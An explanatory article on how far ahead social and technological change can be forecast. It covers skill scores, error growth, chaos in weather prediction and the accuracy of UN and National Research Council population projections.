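# How far ahead social and technological change can be predicted

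## What counts as predicting something in advance

Long-range forecasting is the attempt to predict the state of a population, an economy, a technology or a political situation years before anyone can check. Governments depend on it when they set pension rules or plan power stations, and so do firms when they invest. Forecasts tend to get worse the further ahead they reach, but how quickly varies greatly by subject.

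World population is much easier to predict than economic growth. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compares United Nations projections since 1968 with the UN's latest estimates. Most missed by 1 to 2%, and none by more than 5%, even those that reached three or four decades ahead. Breitung and Knüppel (2021), in *How far can we forecast?*, tested the growth forecasts that the survey firm Consensus Economics collects from professional economists, and found them "barely informative beyond two to four quarters ahead".

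Some of that gap comes from measuring the two kinds of forecast differently. In late 2022 CBO (2022), the budget office of the US Congress, estimated a two-thirds chance that output would change by between −2.0% and 1.8% over the following year. It therefore expected to predict the size of the economy a year ahead to within about 2%, roughly as close as most of the UN's projections came. Growth forecasts look poor only when compared with the assumption that growth will match its historical average. The UN's percentages don't involve that kind of benchmark, so a fair comparison between the fields needs the same measure for both.

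### Skill against a reference forecast

The forecast horizon, or lead time, is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. A reference forecast is a simple rule that requires no special knowledge, such as "no change from today" or "the historical average". Skill is the proportion by which a forecast reduces error compared with the reference forecast. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists, separates skill from accuracy so that forecasters don't get credit for weather that is easy to forecast.

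The usual measure of error is the mean squared error: take the gap between each forecast and its outcome, square it, and average the squares. Squaring makes a single miss of four units cost as much as sixteen misses of one unit. A perfect forecast has an error of zero, and the formula for skill is then

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast ÷ mean squared error of the reference forecast)

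A skill of 1 is perfection. At 0 the forecast is no better than the simple rule, and below 0 it is worse.

Take an invented town of 110,000 people that has grown by 2,000 a year for decades. A planner forecasts its population for the next four years (all figures in thousands):

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 113 | 114 | 117 | 118 | |
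| Planner's forecast | 113 | 115 | 117 | 119 | 0.5 |
| "No change" | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 34.5 |
| "The trend continues" | 112 | 114 | 116 | 118 | 0.5 |

The planner's skill is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 34.5, or 0.99, when measured against "no change", but 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or zero, when measured against "the trend continues". The planner knew that the town was growing, but this was common knowledge. A skill figure therefore means little without its reference, and the honest choice is the toughest simple rule available at the time of the forecast. This is usually the trend for a quantity that climbs steadily and the average for one that hovers around a stable level.

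Given many forecasts, one can calculate skill separately for each lead time and find the skill horizon, the lead time beyond which a forecast no longer beats its reference. Definitions differ slightly. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) uses the first lead time at which skill falls to zero, while *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of airborne particles, uses the longest lead time at which skill is still positive. If skill is positive one and two steps ahead, negative at three and positive again at four, the first definition puts the limit at step three and the second at step four. Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018) explains that Breitung and Knüppel start at the shortest lead time and move to longer ones until a statistical test can no longer distinguish the forecast from the average.

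None of these rules measures a natural limit on prediction. A better model can extend the skill horizon, and a weaker reference forecast will make it look longer. Beyond the horizon, people still have the reference forecast, which may be quite accurate.

### Scoring probabilities and ranges

Many questions about society have a yes-or-no answer, and a careful forecaster answers them with a probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an 80% chance of a change of government scores 0.04 if the government changes and 0.64 if it stays. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

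A good Brier score requires two separate abilities, calibration and resolution. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, checked 743 predictions by staff at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and found them reasonably well calibrated, except that events given more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time. That group contained just eight predictions, so the lapse may be partly bad luck. Resolution is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Prieto gives the example of a stock market in which half of all shares rise each month. Someone who gives every share a 50% chance of rising is perfectly calibrated but will never make any money, because the forecast is the same for every share.

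When forecasters use a fixed set of probabilities, the Brier score equals the calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for the uncertainty of the events themselves, which is 0.25 when half of them happen. Open Philanthropy's overall score was 0.217 and its resolution was 0.037, so its calibration error was only about 0.004. The staff judged their own uncertainty well but could do little to sort likely events from unlikely ones. Their skill relative to the 50% rule was 1 − 0.217 ÷ 0.25, or about 13%.

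A raw Brier score can make forecasts of rare events look better than they are. Suppose a certain kind of crisis strikes one country in a hundred each year. A forecaster who gives every country a 1% chance, which is just the base rate (the frequency in comparable past cases), will earn a Brier score of about 0.01. That looks far better than 0.217, but the forecaster has shown no skill beyond the base rate.

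For quantities, the counterpart of a probability is a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tests 68% intervals for ten-year averages of economic variables. Among variables that tend to return to an average, such as growth per head, intervals from a method that treated each year as an independent draw contained the outcome only 50% of the time in the typical case. A method that treated every shock as permanent had 95% coverage, but its intervals were more than six times as wide. Neither method is much use. High coverage alone proves little, since a range from minus infinity to infinity always contains the outcome, so Lunsford and West also used a score that penalizes both wide intervals and misses.

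### How the wording changes the difficulty

Two questions about the same quantity and the same date can differ greatly in difficulty. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) quotes a 1980 forecast that world population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure for 2000 was about 6.15 billion, so the forecast of the level was about 3% too high. The forecast of the increase was about 10% too high, because the increase leaves out the 4.1 billion people already there in 1975, which makes the same error proportionally larger. As a prediction of when the world would reach 6.35 billion, the forecast was two or three years early.

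The same problem arises with growth rates. In Breitung and Knüppel's tests, forecasts of consumer price inflation seemed to stay informative for about three quarters and forecasts of output growth for only two. But the inflation forecasts covered the change from a year earlier, while the output forecasts covered the change from the previous quarter. A year-on-year rate is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates, some of which the forecaster already knows. A forecaster who assumes the average rate for the unknown quarters will therefore predict the year-on-year rate better than its average does, without any ability to predict those quarters. After allowing for this, Bundesbank researchers concluded that output growth may be slightly more predictable than inflation.

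Averaging over a longer period usually narrows the range of outcomes, because good and bad years partly cancel. CBO's two-thirds interval for growth during 2023 was 3.8 percentage points wide. For average growth over five years, CBO's *Economic Forecasting Record* (2023) gives a two-thirds interval from 0.6 to 3.1%, which is 2.5 points wide. The longer forecast is more accurate but does not necessarily show more skill, since the historical average also predicts five-year growth better than one-year growth.

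Predicting whether something will happen is different from predicting when. If an event has a 5% chance of occurring each year, whatever happened the year before, nobody can name the year of its first occurrence with more than 5% confidence. But the chance that it happens at least once is 40% over ten years and 92% over fifty. A forecaster who predicts that it will happen within fifty years is therefore very likely to be right, despite knowing only the yearly chance.

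### Why the long-range record is hard to learn from

Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tried to learn how far ahead people can predict by checking old forecasts of ten years or more. The few systematic evaluations Muehlhauser found all had serious flaws. Muehlhauser then commissioned a new study from researchers who had done one of the more transparent evaluations, but it was also hard to learn from.

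The most basic problem was vagueness. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to score because nobody said how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Even precise forecasts can be hard to score. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the study found two sources with substantially different figures, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

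The old forecasters also rarely said how sure they were, and when they did, they used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which different readers take to mean very different things. So we can't compute their calibration or resolution. For example, if half of a person's predictions came true, they were well calibrated if they had claimed 50% confidence but overconfident if they had claimed 90%.

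In most cases there was also no reference forecast, meaning a simple rival answer to the same questions. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether a forecaster built a good record by predicting only easy things. The commissioned study did not separate whether an event would happen from when. It treated every statement as a claim that some event would first occur around a certain year, which led to odd verdicts on many of them. Muehlhauser adds that the original forecasters often had little reason to try hard, because nobody had planned to check their forecasts.

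These findings disqualify most of the evidence for and against long-range forecasting, including the familiar lists of prescient or foolish predictions, which people can pick to suit any conclusion. They do not show that long-range forecasting fails. For the review, Muehlhauser looked for large and fairly varied collections of forecasts, and set aside studies confined to variables with long data series or to a single narrow field, where the evidence is better. In a LessWrong discussion, *How feasible is long range forecasting*, one commenter objected that the question is far too general to have a yes-or-no answer. That seems right, and it is a reason to consider one domain at a time.

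### Three kinds of evidence

Some organisations have published the same kind of forecast for decades, such as the UN's population projections and CBO's economic forecasts, so researchers can compare each edition with what followed. Hindsight can't influence these forecasts because they were published before the outcome. CBO also uses its past errors to set the width of its current intervals. But few long-range forecasts can be checked this way. The longest projection in the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) looked 40 years ahead and missed world population by 4%, and a single result like that could be partly luck.

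Researchers can produce more cases with a hindcast, which tests a forecasting method on past data using only what was known at each date. For growth per head, Lunsford and West gave each method the data for 1871 to 1918 and had it forecast average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They then moved forward one year and repeated the exercise until the data ran out in 2020. This produced 93 ten-year forecasts per country, but the periods overlap, so far fewer are independent. About 150 years of data allow at most ten separate tests at ten years, four at 25 and two at 50. Hindsight can also affect the results. Lunsford and West had only the latest revised figures, which were not available at the time, and three of their six methods come from a 2016 paper.

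In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same precisely worded questions and the organisers score all the answers. This fixes most of the faults that Muehlhauser found, and it stops forecasters from choosing their own questions, which can distort results. Open Philanthropy's predictions showed no clear loss of accuracy at longer lead times, but Prieto suspects that staff avoided distant questions that looked hopeless. Even in a tournament, long-range forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a long-running study of expert judgment in 2005, some of its questions looked 25 years ahead, but only a few of the ten-year answers had come due. Forecasting Research's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports a similar wait. Participants estimated risks up to 2100,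 but their accuracy on short-term questions has so far provided little evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

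## Why forecasts lose skill with distance

Several processes make distant forecasts worse than near ones, and most social quantities are subject to more than one. The processes differ in how fast they make errors grow and in whether the errors ever stop growing.

### Memory that fades

If an economy grows unusually fast this year, some of the causes will still be at work next year, so growth will probably be a little above average then too. Persistence is the degree to which a quantity's present value carries over into later values. In the simplest model, each year keeps a fraction ρ (rho) of last year's deviation from the long-run average and adds a new shock that nobody can foresee:

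deviation this year = ρ × deviation last year + new shock

When ρ is below 1, the quantity tends to return to its average after a disturbance, which economists call mean reversion. The best forecast for h years ahead is the average plus ρ^h times today's deviation. With ρ = 0.5, growth that is 2 points above average today should be about 1 point above it next year and half a point the year after. The new shocks account for everything else. Variance, the average squared deviation, measures how much a quantity moves around, and the share of it that a forecaster can predict h years ahead is

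forecastable share = ρ^(2h)

This share is also the forecast's skill against the historical average, if the forecaster knows ρ and the average exactly. Lunsford and West estimated ρ for ten economic variables in rich countries, using annual records that mostly start in the 1870s. The table shows the formula's results for four of their median estimates.

| | Persistence (ρ) | Share forecastable 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
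|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP per person | 0.24 | 6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.62 | 38% | 15% | 1% |
| Population growth | 0.81 | 66% | 43% | 12% |
| Short-term interest rates | 0.90 | 81% | 66% | 35% |

Forecast error rises steeply with distance at first and then levels off, because the error of a forecast that gives the average is no larger than the quantity's ordinary variability. Forecasts of a single year's economic growth are therefore about as accurate 20 years ahead as three, and have no real skill at either distance.

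Small differences in persistence have large effects at longer lead times. The middle half of the estimates for population growth ran from 0.63 to 0.91, which puts the forecastable share five years ahead between 1% and 39%. The model uses only the variable's own latest value, so a forecaster who knows a country's age structure or its central bank's plans may be able to predict further ahead than these figures suggest.

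### Shocks that accumulate

For long-term interest rates, Lunsford and West's median estimate of ρ was 1.00, the value at which a disturbance never fades. A quantity that behaves like this and also has a trend is a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock that permanently shifts its level. Many economic quantities, such as total output, behave roughly like this even when their growth rates return to an average.

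After h years the level contains h new shocks. If the shocks are independent their variances add up, so the error variance grows in proportion to h and the typical error in proportion to its square root. The forecaster must also estimate the drift from past steps, which contain shocks of their own. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula that covers both problems. Leaving out a small correction for short data series, it is

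error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

Here K² is the variance of one year's shock and m is the number of past steps used to estimate the drift. The h term comes from future shocks, and the h²/m term comes from the error in the estimated drift, which recurs in every year of the forecast. The drift error becomes the larger of the two once the forecast covers more years than the data.

Take an invented index that rises by 2 points a year on average, with shocks that also have a typical size of 2 points, and a forecaster with 25 years of data. The typical errors, in points, are:

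| Years ahead | Level, if the forecaster knows the true drift | Level, with the drift estimated | Average yearly rise, with the drift estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 14.1 | 24.5 | 0.5 |

The forecast of the average rise over 25 years misses by about 0.6 points a year. A forecast of the rise in year 25 alone would miss by about 2 points, because there are no other years to offset its shock. A forecast of the level in year 25 misses by 14 points, which is the error in the average rise multiplied by 25. Averaging over a longer future reduces the error in the average rise, but with 25 years of data that error never falls below 0.4 points, because the forecaster still doesn't know the true drift.

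A forecast's skill can increase with distance even as its error grows. Measured against a reference forecast of "no change", the trend forecast in this example has a skill of 48% one year ahead and 92% after 25 years, because the effect of the trend grows faster than that of the shocks. It has no skill when the reference forecast is that the trend continues.

The formula assumes that shocks in different years are independent. Farmer and Lafond found that a bad year for technology costs is often followed by another, and extended the formula to allow for this. If half of each shock repeats in the following year, the error variance at long lead times is about 1.8 times as large as with independent shocks, for the same year-to-year variability.

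### Small errors that double

Some systems would be hard to predict even without random shocks, because small mistakes about the present grow into large ones. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review of research on the limits of prediction, name this sensitivity, known as chaos, as one of two main sources of unpredictability. The other is interaction between a system's parts, which can amplify or damp a disturbance. In the simplest chaotic case the error doubles at regular intervals of d days:

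error after h days = starting error × 2^(h/d)

A forecast's error grows slowly at first, then faster, until the forecast is no better than a guess. If the error doubles every d days, halving the starting error delays that point by d days, however accurate the measurements already are. Cutting the starting error to a tenth delays it by about 3.3d days.

Weather forecasting is the best-studied case. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 report in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, making the initial measurements ten times as accurate would lengthen forecasts by nearly 17 days. But they cite a 2019 study in which a tenfold improvement extended useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days in total.

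Very small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this in two physics-based models, where the smallest starting errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. This is the "butterfly effect" in its strict sense, and it implies a limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however precise the measurements.

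Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week figure. They used the known outcomes for 2020 to work out which starting conditions would have given the best forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model. With those conditions, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. Such starting conditions therefore exist for the model, but nobody has found a way to identify them in time to make a real forecast. Part of the gain also came from offsetting GraphCast's own faults. The adjusted conditions cut its error at ten days by 86%, but cut the error of a second model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%.

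Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that tiny errors did not grow rapidly in the AI weather models they tested, which they attribute to training data that leave out small, fast movements of air. When they ran versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of one hour instead of 24, error growth came closer to what physics predicts, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. The 33-day figure may therefore reflect the AI model more than the atmosphere.

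Social forecasters rarely have equations from which to calculate how long errors take to double. But the arithmetic of doubling is a reason not to assume that much better data on the present will let them predict much further ahead.

### Luck built into the outcome

A forecaster might know everything relevant about a new song or a rumour and still not know how far it will spread. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict the size of cascades on Twitter, meaning how many times users would repost a link. Using 852 million posts from February 2015, they trained a model on the first three weeks and used it to predict cascade sizes in the last week.

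Facts about the content, even including how well the same link had done before, explained less than 5% of the variance in cascade size. Basic facts about the person posting, such as follower count, explained nearly 20%. Adding that person's past success raised the figure to 42%, or 48% for the posts with the fullest data. Past success alone explained almost as much as all the factors combined, so Martin and colleagues suspected that much of the unexplained variance was due to luck.

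Researchers simulated a network of 7 million users in which each person who received an item passed it on with a fixed probability. They could start the same item from the same person 1,000 times and see how much the size of the resulting cascade varied. When all items were identical and the settings matched Twitter's average cascade, perfect knowledge of the starting point explained 93% of the variance in size. When the items differed in contagiousness by 15%, that fell to 60%, even though the forecaster still knew exactly how contagious each one was. The likely reason is that more contagious items produce bigger cascades, whose sizes vary more. Imperfect estimates of contagiousness reduced the explained share further.

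The simulation is much simpler than a real social network, and the share of variance explained depends heavily on a few huge hits. So neither 93% nor 60% is a measured limit for Twitter, and new kinds of information could still raise the 48%. But the simulation does show that even perfect knowledge of the starting conditions may not give a perfect forecast.

When early success tends to breed later success, forecast error depends less on how many days ahead the forecast is made than on whether the spread has begun. A film's opening weekend, for example, is a good predictor of its total takings. Before the release there is no such signal, so a forecast made a week ahead may not be much better than one made a year ahead.

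### Structural breaks

All the formulas so far assume that the process generating the data stays the same. A structural break is a lasting change in that process, such as a new monetary system or a technology that changes how an industry works. Longer forecasts are more likely to run into a break, since even a 2% chance each year gives a 64% chance of at least one break in fifty years.

Suppose that five years ago the drift of the invented index fell from 2 points a year to 1. A forecaster who averages the last 25 years will estimate a drift of 1.8 and overshoot by 20 points after another 25 years, on top of the ordinary error. A forecaster who knows the date of the break can use only the five years since, but so little data gives a poor estimate of the new drift. Both forecasters have a typical error of about 24 points, compared with 14 if there had been no break. Real forecasters seldom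 know the date, and a chance run of low years can look just like a break.

How much breaks reduce forecasting skill has to be judged from each field's record. Farmer and Lafond saw several clear breaks in their technology data, but found that they weren't large or frequent enough to make forecasting useless. Lunsford and West tested only models without breaks, and none gave reliable intervals 50 years ahead. Breaks may be part of the reason, but it is hard to tell with so few independent 50-year periods.

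### People reacting to the forecast

Unlike the weather, people can read forecasts about themselves and may change what they do in response. Xu and colleagues count this ability to adapt among the core features of complex systems.

Suppose a health agency expects 1,000 hospital admissions for flu if nobody changes their behaviour, and every 100 admissions it predicts in public lead people to take precautions that prevent 25. If the agency announces 1,000, there will be 750. If it announces 800, precautions will prevent 200 and the forecast will be correct. So a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it, but only if the forecaster knows how strongly they will react. If precautions might prevent anywhere from 10 to 40 admissions for every 100 predicted, an announcement of 800 could lead to between 680 and 920.

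People's reactions to a forecast can change whether it comes true. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause the run that brings it down. In financial markets, traders who expect a share to rise tomorrow buy it today, which moves the rise to today and removes the pattern they had spotted. Some patterns remain, though, as Xu and colleagues describe evidence that prices still depend somewhat on their recent past over seconds or minutes.

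People can react to a forecast in ways that change the outcome. A longer lead time usually gives them more opportunity to do so, although there is no standard error curve for this process. For example, governments may change pension rules because of a forecast of a shortfall decades away. Forecasters often deal with this by publishing a conditional forecast, which states what will follow if, say, policy stays the same. If policy then changes, the outcome doesn't show whether the forecast was right, and a forecast that helped prevent a problem can look mistaken.

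### A limit set by the data

When a forecast fails, the model may be poor or the data may contain too little information about the future. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, separates the two with information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. The method scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. The expected loss then splits exactly into two parts:

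expected loss = uncertainty that remains after using the data + penalty for the model's faults

A better model can shrink the penalty but not the remaining uncertainty. Catt calls the most that any model could gain over the historical frequencies "forecastability", and its value at each lead time the forecastability profile. For the fading-memory model, with normally distributed shocks, it is

forecastability = −½ × ln(1 − ρ^(2h))

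With Lunsford and West's estimates, this gives 0.53 for population growth one year ahead and 0.03 for growth in GDP per person. The best possible forecast of population growth would give the actual outcome about 70% more probability than the historical frequencies do, but for growth in GDP per person it would give only 3% more. A more elaborate model of the same data couldn't do better. Catt credits the underlying identity to earlier work on climate.

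Forecastability doesn't have to fall steadily as lead time grows. A second paper by Catt, *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026), works through an artificial monthly series with a strong yearly cycle. Forecastability is 0.14 one month ahead, almost zero at six months, and 0.49 at twelve. If the skill horizon were defined as the first lead time without skill, it would fall well before the most predictable month.

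The limit depends on the data used. A leading indicator can make some lead times predictable that weren't before, and incomplete data can make others unpredictable. *Predictability limit of partially observed systems* (Abeliuk, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that observing only a random sample of events weakens the link between a series' present and future values. It estimates that in the 1% to 10% samples of Twitter posts that researchers often use, this link may be half as strong as in the full data. Related outside signals could not fully make up for the loss, but its size varied. The correlation between flu outbreaks and Google search data hardly changed, because the outbreaks are so large compared with the sampling noise.

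Catt reports that in a test on more than 42,000 time series, those measured as more forecastable generally had smaller forecast errors later. The measurement works best with at least 200 observations, but annual records that begin in the 1870s contain only about 150. After a structural break, the earlier measurement may no longer apply, and a new one can require a lot more data.

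## Population: forecasting people already born

Most people alive today will still be alive in 30 years. The National Research Council cites a 1998 World Bank projection that about half of the people then living would survive to 2050 and make up a third of the population. Forecasters can already count the people alive today, so they have to estimate only how many will die or move and how many children they will have. This slow turnover is also why population growth persists more from year to year than economic growth does.

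### The cohort-component method

Almost all population forecasters, including those at the UN, use the cohort-component method. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, and the components are births, deaths and migration. The forecaster divides the population by sex and age, typically into five-year age groups, and moves it forward five years at a time:

1. Multiply each group by its survival ratio, the share expected to live another five years, and move the survivors up to the next group.
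2. Multiply the number of women in each childbearing group by the births expected per woman, add up the results and subtract infant deaths. This gives the new youngest group.
3. Add the expected immigrants to each group and subtract the emigrants.
4. Start again from the new figures.

*Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, 2014) describes these steps as a series of accounting identities. The arithmetic adds no error of its own, so the hard part is choosing the future rates of survival, birth and migration.

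Suppose a country has 500,000 people aged 20, and a forecaster wants to know how many 40-year-olds it will have in 20 years. Future birth rates don't affect the answer, because all of those people have already been born. If 2% of the group die and 15,000 more people of the same age arrive than leave, there will be 500,000 − 10,000 + 15,000 = 505,000. If deaths are 50% higher, there will be 500,000, or about 1% fewer. If deaths stay at 2% but net migration is zero, there will be 490,000, or about 3% fewer.

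The number of 10-year-olds in 20 years is much less certain, because none of them has been born yet. Forecasters know roughly how many women will be of childbearing age, but if those women have a quarter fewer children than expected, there will be a quarter fewer 10-year-olds.

An error in the birth rate takes decades to work through the whole population. Take another invented country, with a million people in each 20-year age group up to 79. To keep the sums simple, nobody migrates or dies before 80, and all the births in each 20-year period are to people aged 20 to 39 at its start. The forecaster expects two children per woman, which would keep the population at 4 million, but women have only 1.6. The actual population, in thousands, is then:

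| Age | Today | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 60 years | After 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 640 | 640 |
| 20–39 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 640 |
| 40–59 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| 60–79 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Total | 4,000 | 3,800 | 3,600 | 3,240 | 2,880 |
| Forecast too high by | 0% | 5% | 11% | 23% | 39% |

The forecast of people aged 40 to 59 is exactly right for 40 years, even though the forecast of births was wrong from the first day. The error in the total population grows faster after 40 years, because the children who were never born would by then have started having children themselves.

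The same delay explains why a young population keeps growing after its birth rate falls. Large groups of girls have yet to reach childbearing age, so births stay high even when each woman has fewer children. Demographers call this momentum. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* attributes about 1.4 billion people, or 79% of the growth expected by 2054, to today's youthful age structure.

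### How accurate past projections have been

The National Research Council compared old projections, mainly by the UN and the World Bank, with the UN's 1998 estimates. The UN's projections of world population in 2000 were all too high, by 1 to 7% and by 2.8% on average. Only the 1968 projection was off by more than 4%.

Our World in Data found no error above 5%, partly because it used newer estimates of the past. In 1998 the UN put the world population in 2000 at 6.06 billion, but the figure is now about 6.15 billion, so old projections that were too high now look more accurate. Such revisions are common. The UN's yearbooks changed the estimate for 1950 seventeen times between 1951 and 1996.

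Projections for single countries were much less accurate. The average error, ignoring its direction, was just under 5% five years ahead. It grew by about 2.5 percentage points with each additional five years and reached 17% at thirty years. A few very large errors raise these averages, and the median error was only 2% at five years. But 30-year projections were more than 30% too high for one country in ten and more than 20% too low for another one in ten.

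To judge forecasting skill, the National Research Council also calculated how accurate two simple rules would have been. One held each country's population constant, and the other held its growth rate at the level of the previous five years.

| Years ahead | Average error of published projections | "No change" | "Recent growth continues" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.6% |
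| 10 | 6.9% | 17.4% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 30.6% | 14.5% |
| 30 | 17.2% | 41.0% | 22.6% |

Comparing the demographers directly with the simple rules is unfair, because the rules start from the population as the UN estimated it in 1998. The demographers had only the data of their day, and their starting figures were off by about 3% on average. Without an adjustment for this, they seem to lose to the growth rule at five and ten years. With it, their error at 20 years was about a third of the "no change" rule's and two-thirds of the growth rule's, which is a skill of about 35% against the growth rule, measured with absolute rather than squared errors. Their advantage over the growth rule increases the further ahead they forecast, because a constant growth rate takes no account of a changing age structure or a falling birth rate.

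Projections of world population were more accurate than projections for individual countries because many of the country errors cancelled. If forecasters miss a million migrants, one country's projection is too high and another's too low, but the world total is unaffected. Forecasters also did best on the largest countries, which matter most to the total. Twenty years ahead, the average error was 4% for countries with at least 100 million people, which hold about 60% of the world's population, and 19% for countries with under a million. Errors that most countries share don't cancel, however. The projections for 2000 were all too high, largely because fertility in several countries fell faster than expected.

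### Which inputs go wrong, and when

Over short periods, population projections go wrong mainly because of errors in the starting count. These errors accounted for at least 60% of the bias in five-year projections, but only about 20% of the error at twenty years and 10% at thirty. They can be large, as in Nigeria, where the UN cut its population estimates by almost 30% after the 1991 census.

Migration is the hardest component to predict. Forecasters got even the direction of net migration right in only 60% of cases. This mattered little for most countries because the flows were small. The exceptions mostly involved sudden movements, such as workers going to oil-rich states or refugees leaving a war, and in a few small countries these exceeded 5% of the population in a year. Such movements are a large part of why 25-year projections for countries in the Middle East and North Africa were off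 by almost 25% on average. Across all countries, migration contributed at least as much error as fertility, and its contribution stayed roughly the same at every lead time.

Errors about deaths matter less for the total population, because most deaths occur after childbearing age. Forecasters generally expected life expectancy to rise more slowly than it did, except in sub-Saharan Africa, where projections were almost five years too high after 20 years. The National Research Council suggests HIV/AIDS, weak economic growth and slow improvement in health systems as possible causes.

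Fertility errors grow with the length of the projection, and they accounted for three to four times as much error as mortality. Fertility errors affect the youngest ages and mortality errors the oldest. In 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, forecasters expected 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 and over. For people aged 15 to 64, errors for major world regions were no more than 2% in either direction. This accurate range shrinks as projections get longer, and 25 years ahead it begins at age 25.

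How far ahead population can be forecast depends on which figure someone needs. A pension planner can forecast the number of workers in 2045 fairly well, but a school planner can't forecast the number of pupils as confidently.

### Why forecasters kept expecting too many births

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life if today's birth rates at each age stayed the same. Replacement fertility, the level that keeps a population stable in the long run without migration, is about 2.1 in rich countries. According to Eberstadt and Norrick's *Peak Human Is Coming Sooner Than You Think* (2026), demographers assumed for decades that region after region would settle at a little over two births per woman.

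The UN built a version of this assumption into its method. In its 2008 revision, it assumed that fertility in most countries would fall to 1.85 children per woman and stay there. Where fertility was already lower, it would rise by 0.05 every five years until it reached 1.85. The UN also published "high" and "low" versions, with fertility half a child higher or lower, but gave no probability for either.

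Raftery and colleagues developed a population forecasting method that gives probabilities. It models falling fertility as a curve that declines slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A single country has at most 12 five-year data points, too few to fit such a curve reliably, so the method also uses data from other countries. A computer then draws 2,000 possible paths for fertility and 2,000 for life expectancy, and runs them through the cohort-component method. The 80% prediction interval is the range that contains the middle 80% of the results.

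The results for Egypt show that the size of its population in 2100 is very uncertain, but that the population will almost certainly be much older. The 80% interval for the population in 2100 ran from 96 to 184 million. Egypt had 10.7 people aged 20 to 64 for each person aged 65 or over at the time, and the interval for that ratio in 2100 was 1.0 to 2.0.

The UN used the method's fertility forecasts in its 2010 revision. For countries where fertility had fallen below two and then risen for two consecutive five-year periods, the method used the fading-memory model from the previous section, with a long-run average of 2.1 and a persistence of 0.89 per five-year period. For a country at 1.3, expected fertility was about 1.4 after five years and 1.85 after fifty. The typical shock was 0.10 children, which implies long-run fertility between about 1.7 and 2.5 in 95% of cases. Raftery and colleagues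 estimated these numbers from 21 countries, 19 of them European. They chose countries where fertility had already recovered, so the data gave little evidence about whether it would recover elsewhere.

In 2012 the demographers Basten, Coleman and Gu objected to the assumption for South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan. They argued that it rested on European experience, that the national statistical agencies expected lower fertility, and that people there showed little desire for more children. Raftery and colleagues didn't fully accept this, but they tested a model in which each country had its own long-run average. Singapore was the only one of the five that had begun a recovery by their definition, and in this model its fertility settled at 1.5 children per woman instead of 2.1.

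Even a fertility rate of 1.5 now looks high. Singapore's rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in the decade to 2025 (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). South Korea's has risen for two years but is still only about 0.8. The journalist John Burn-Murdoch found that UN demographers had predicted 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, about 50% more than the actual 230,000.

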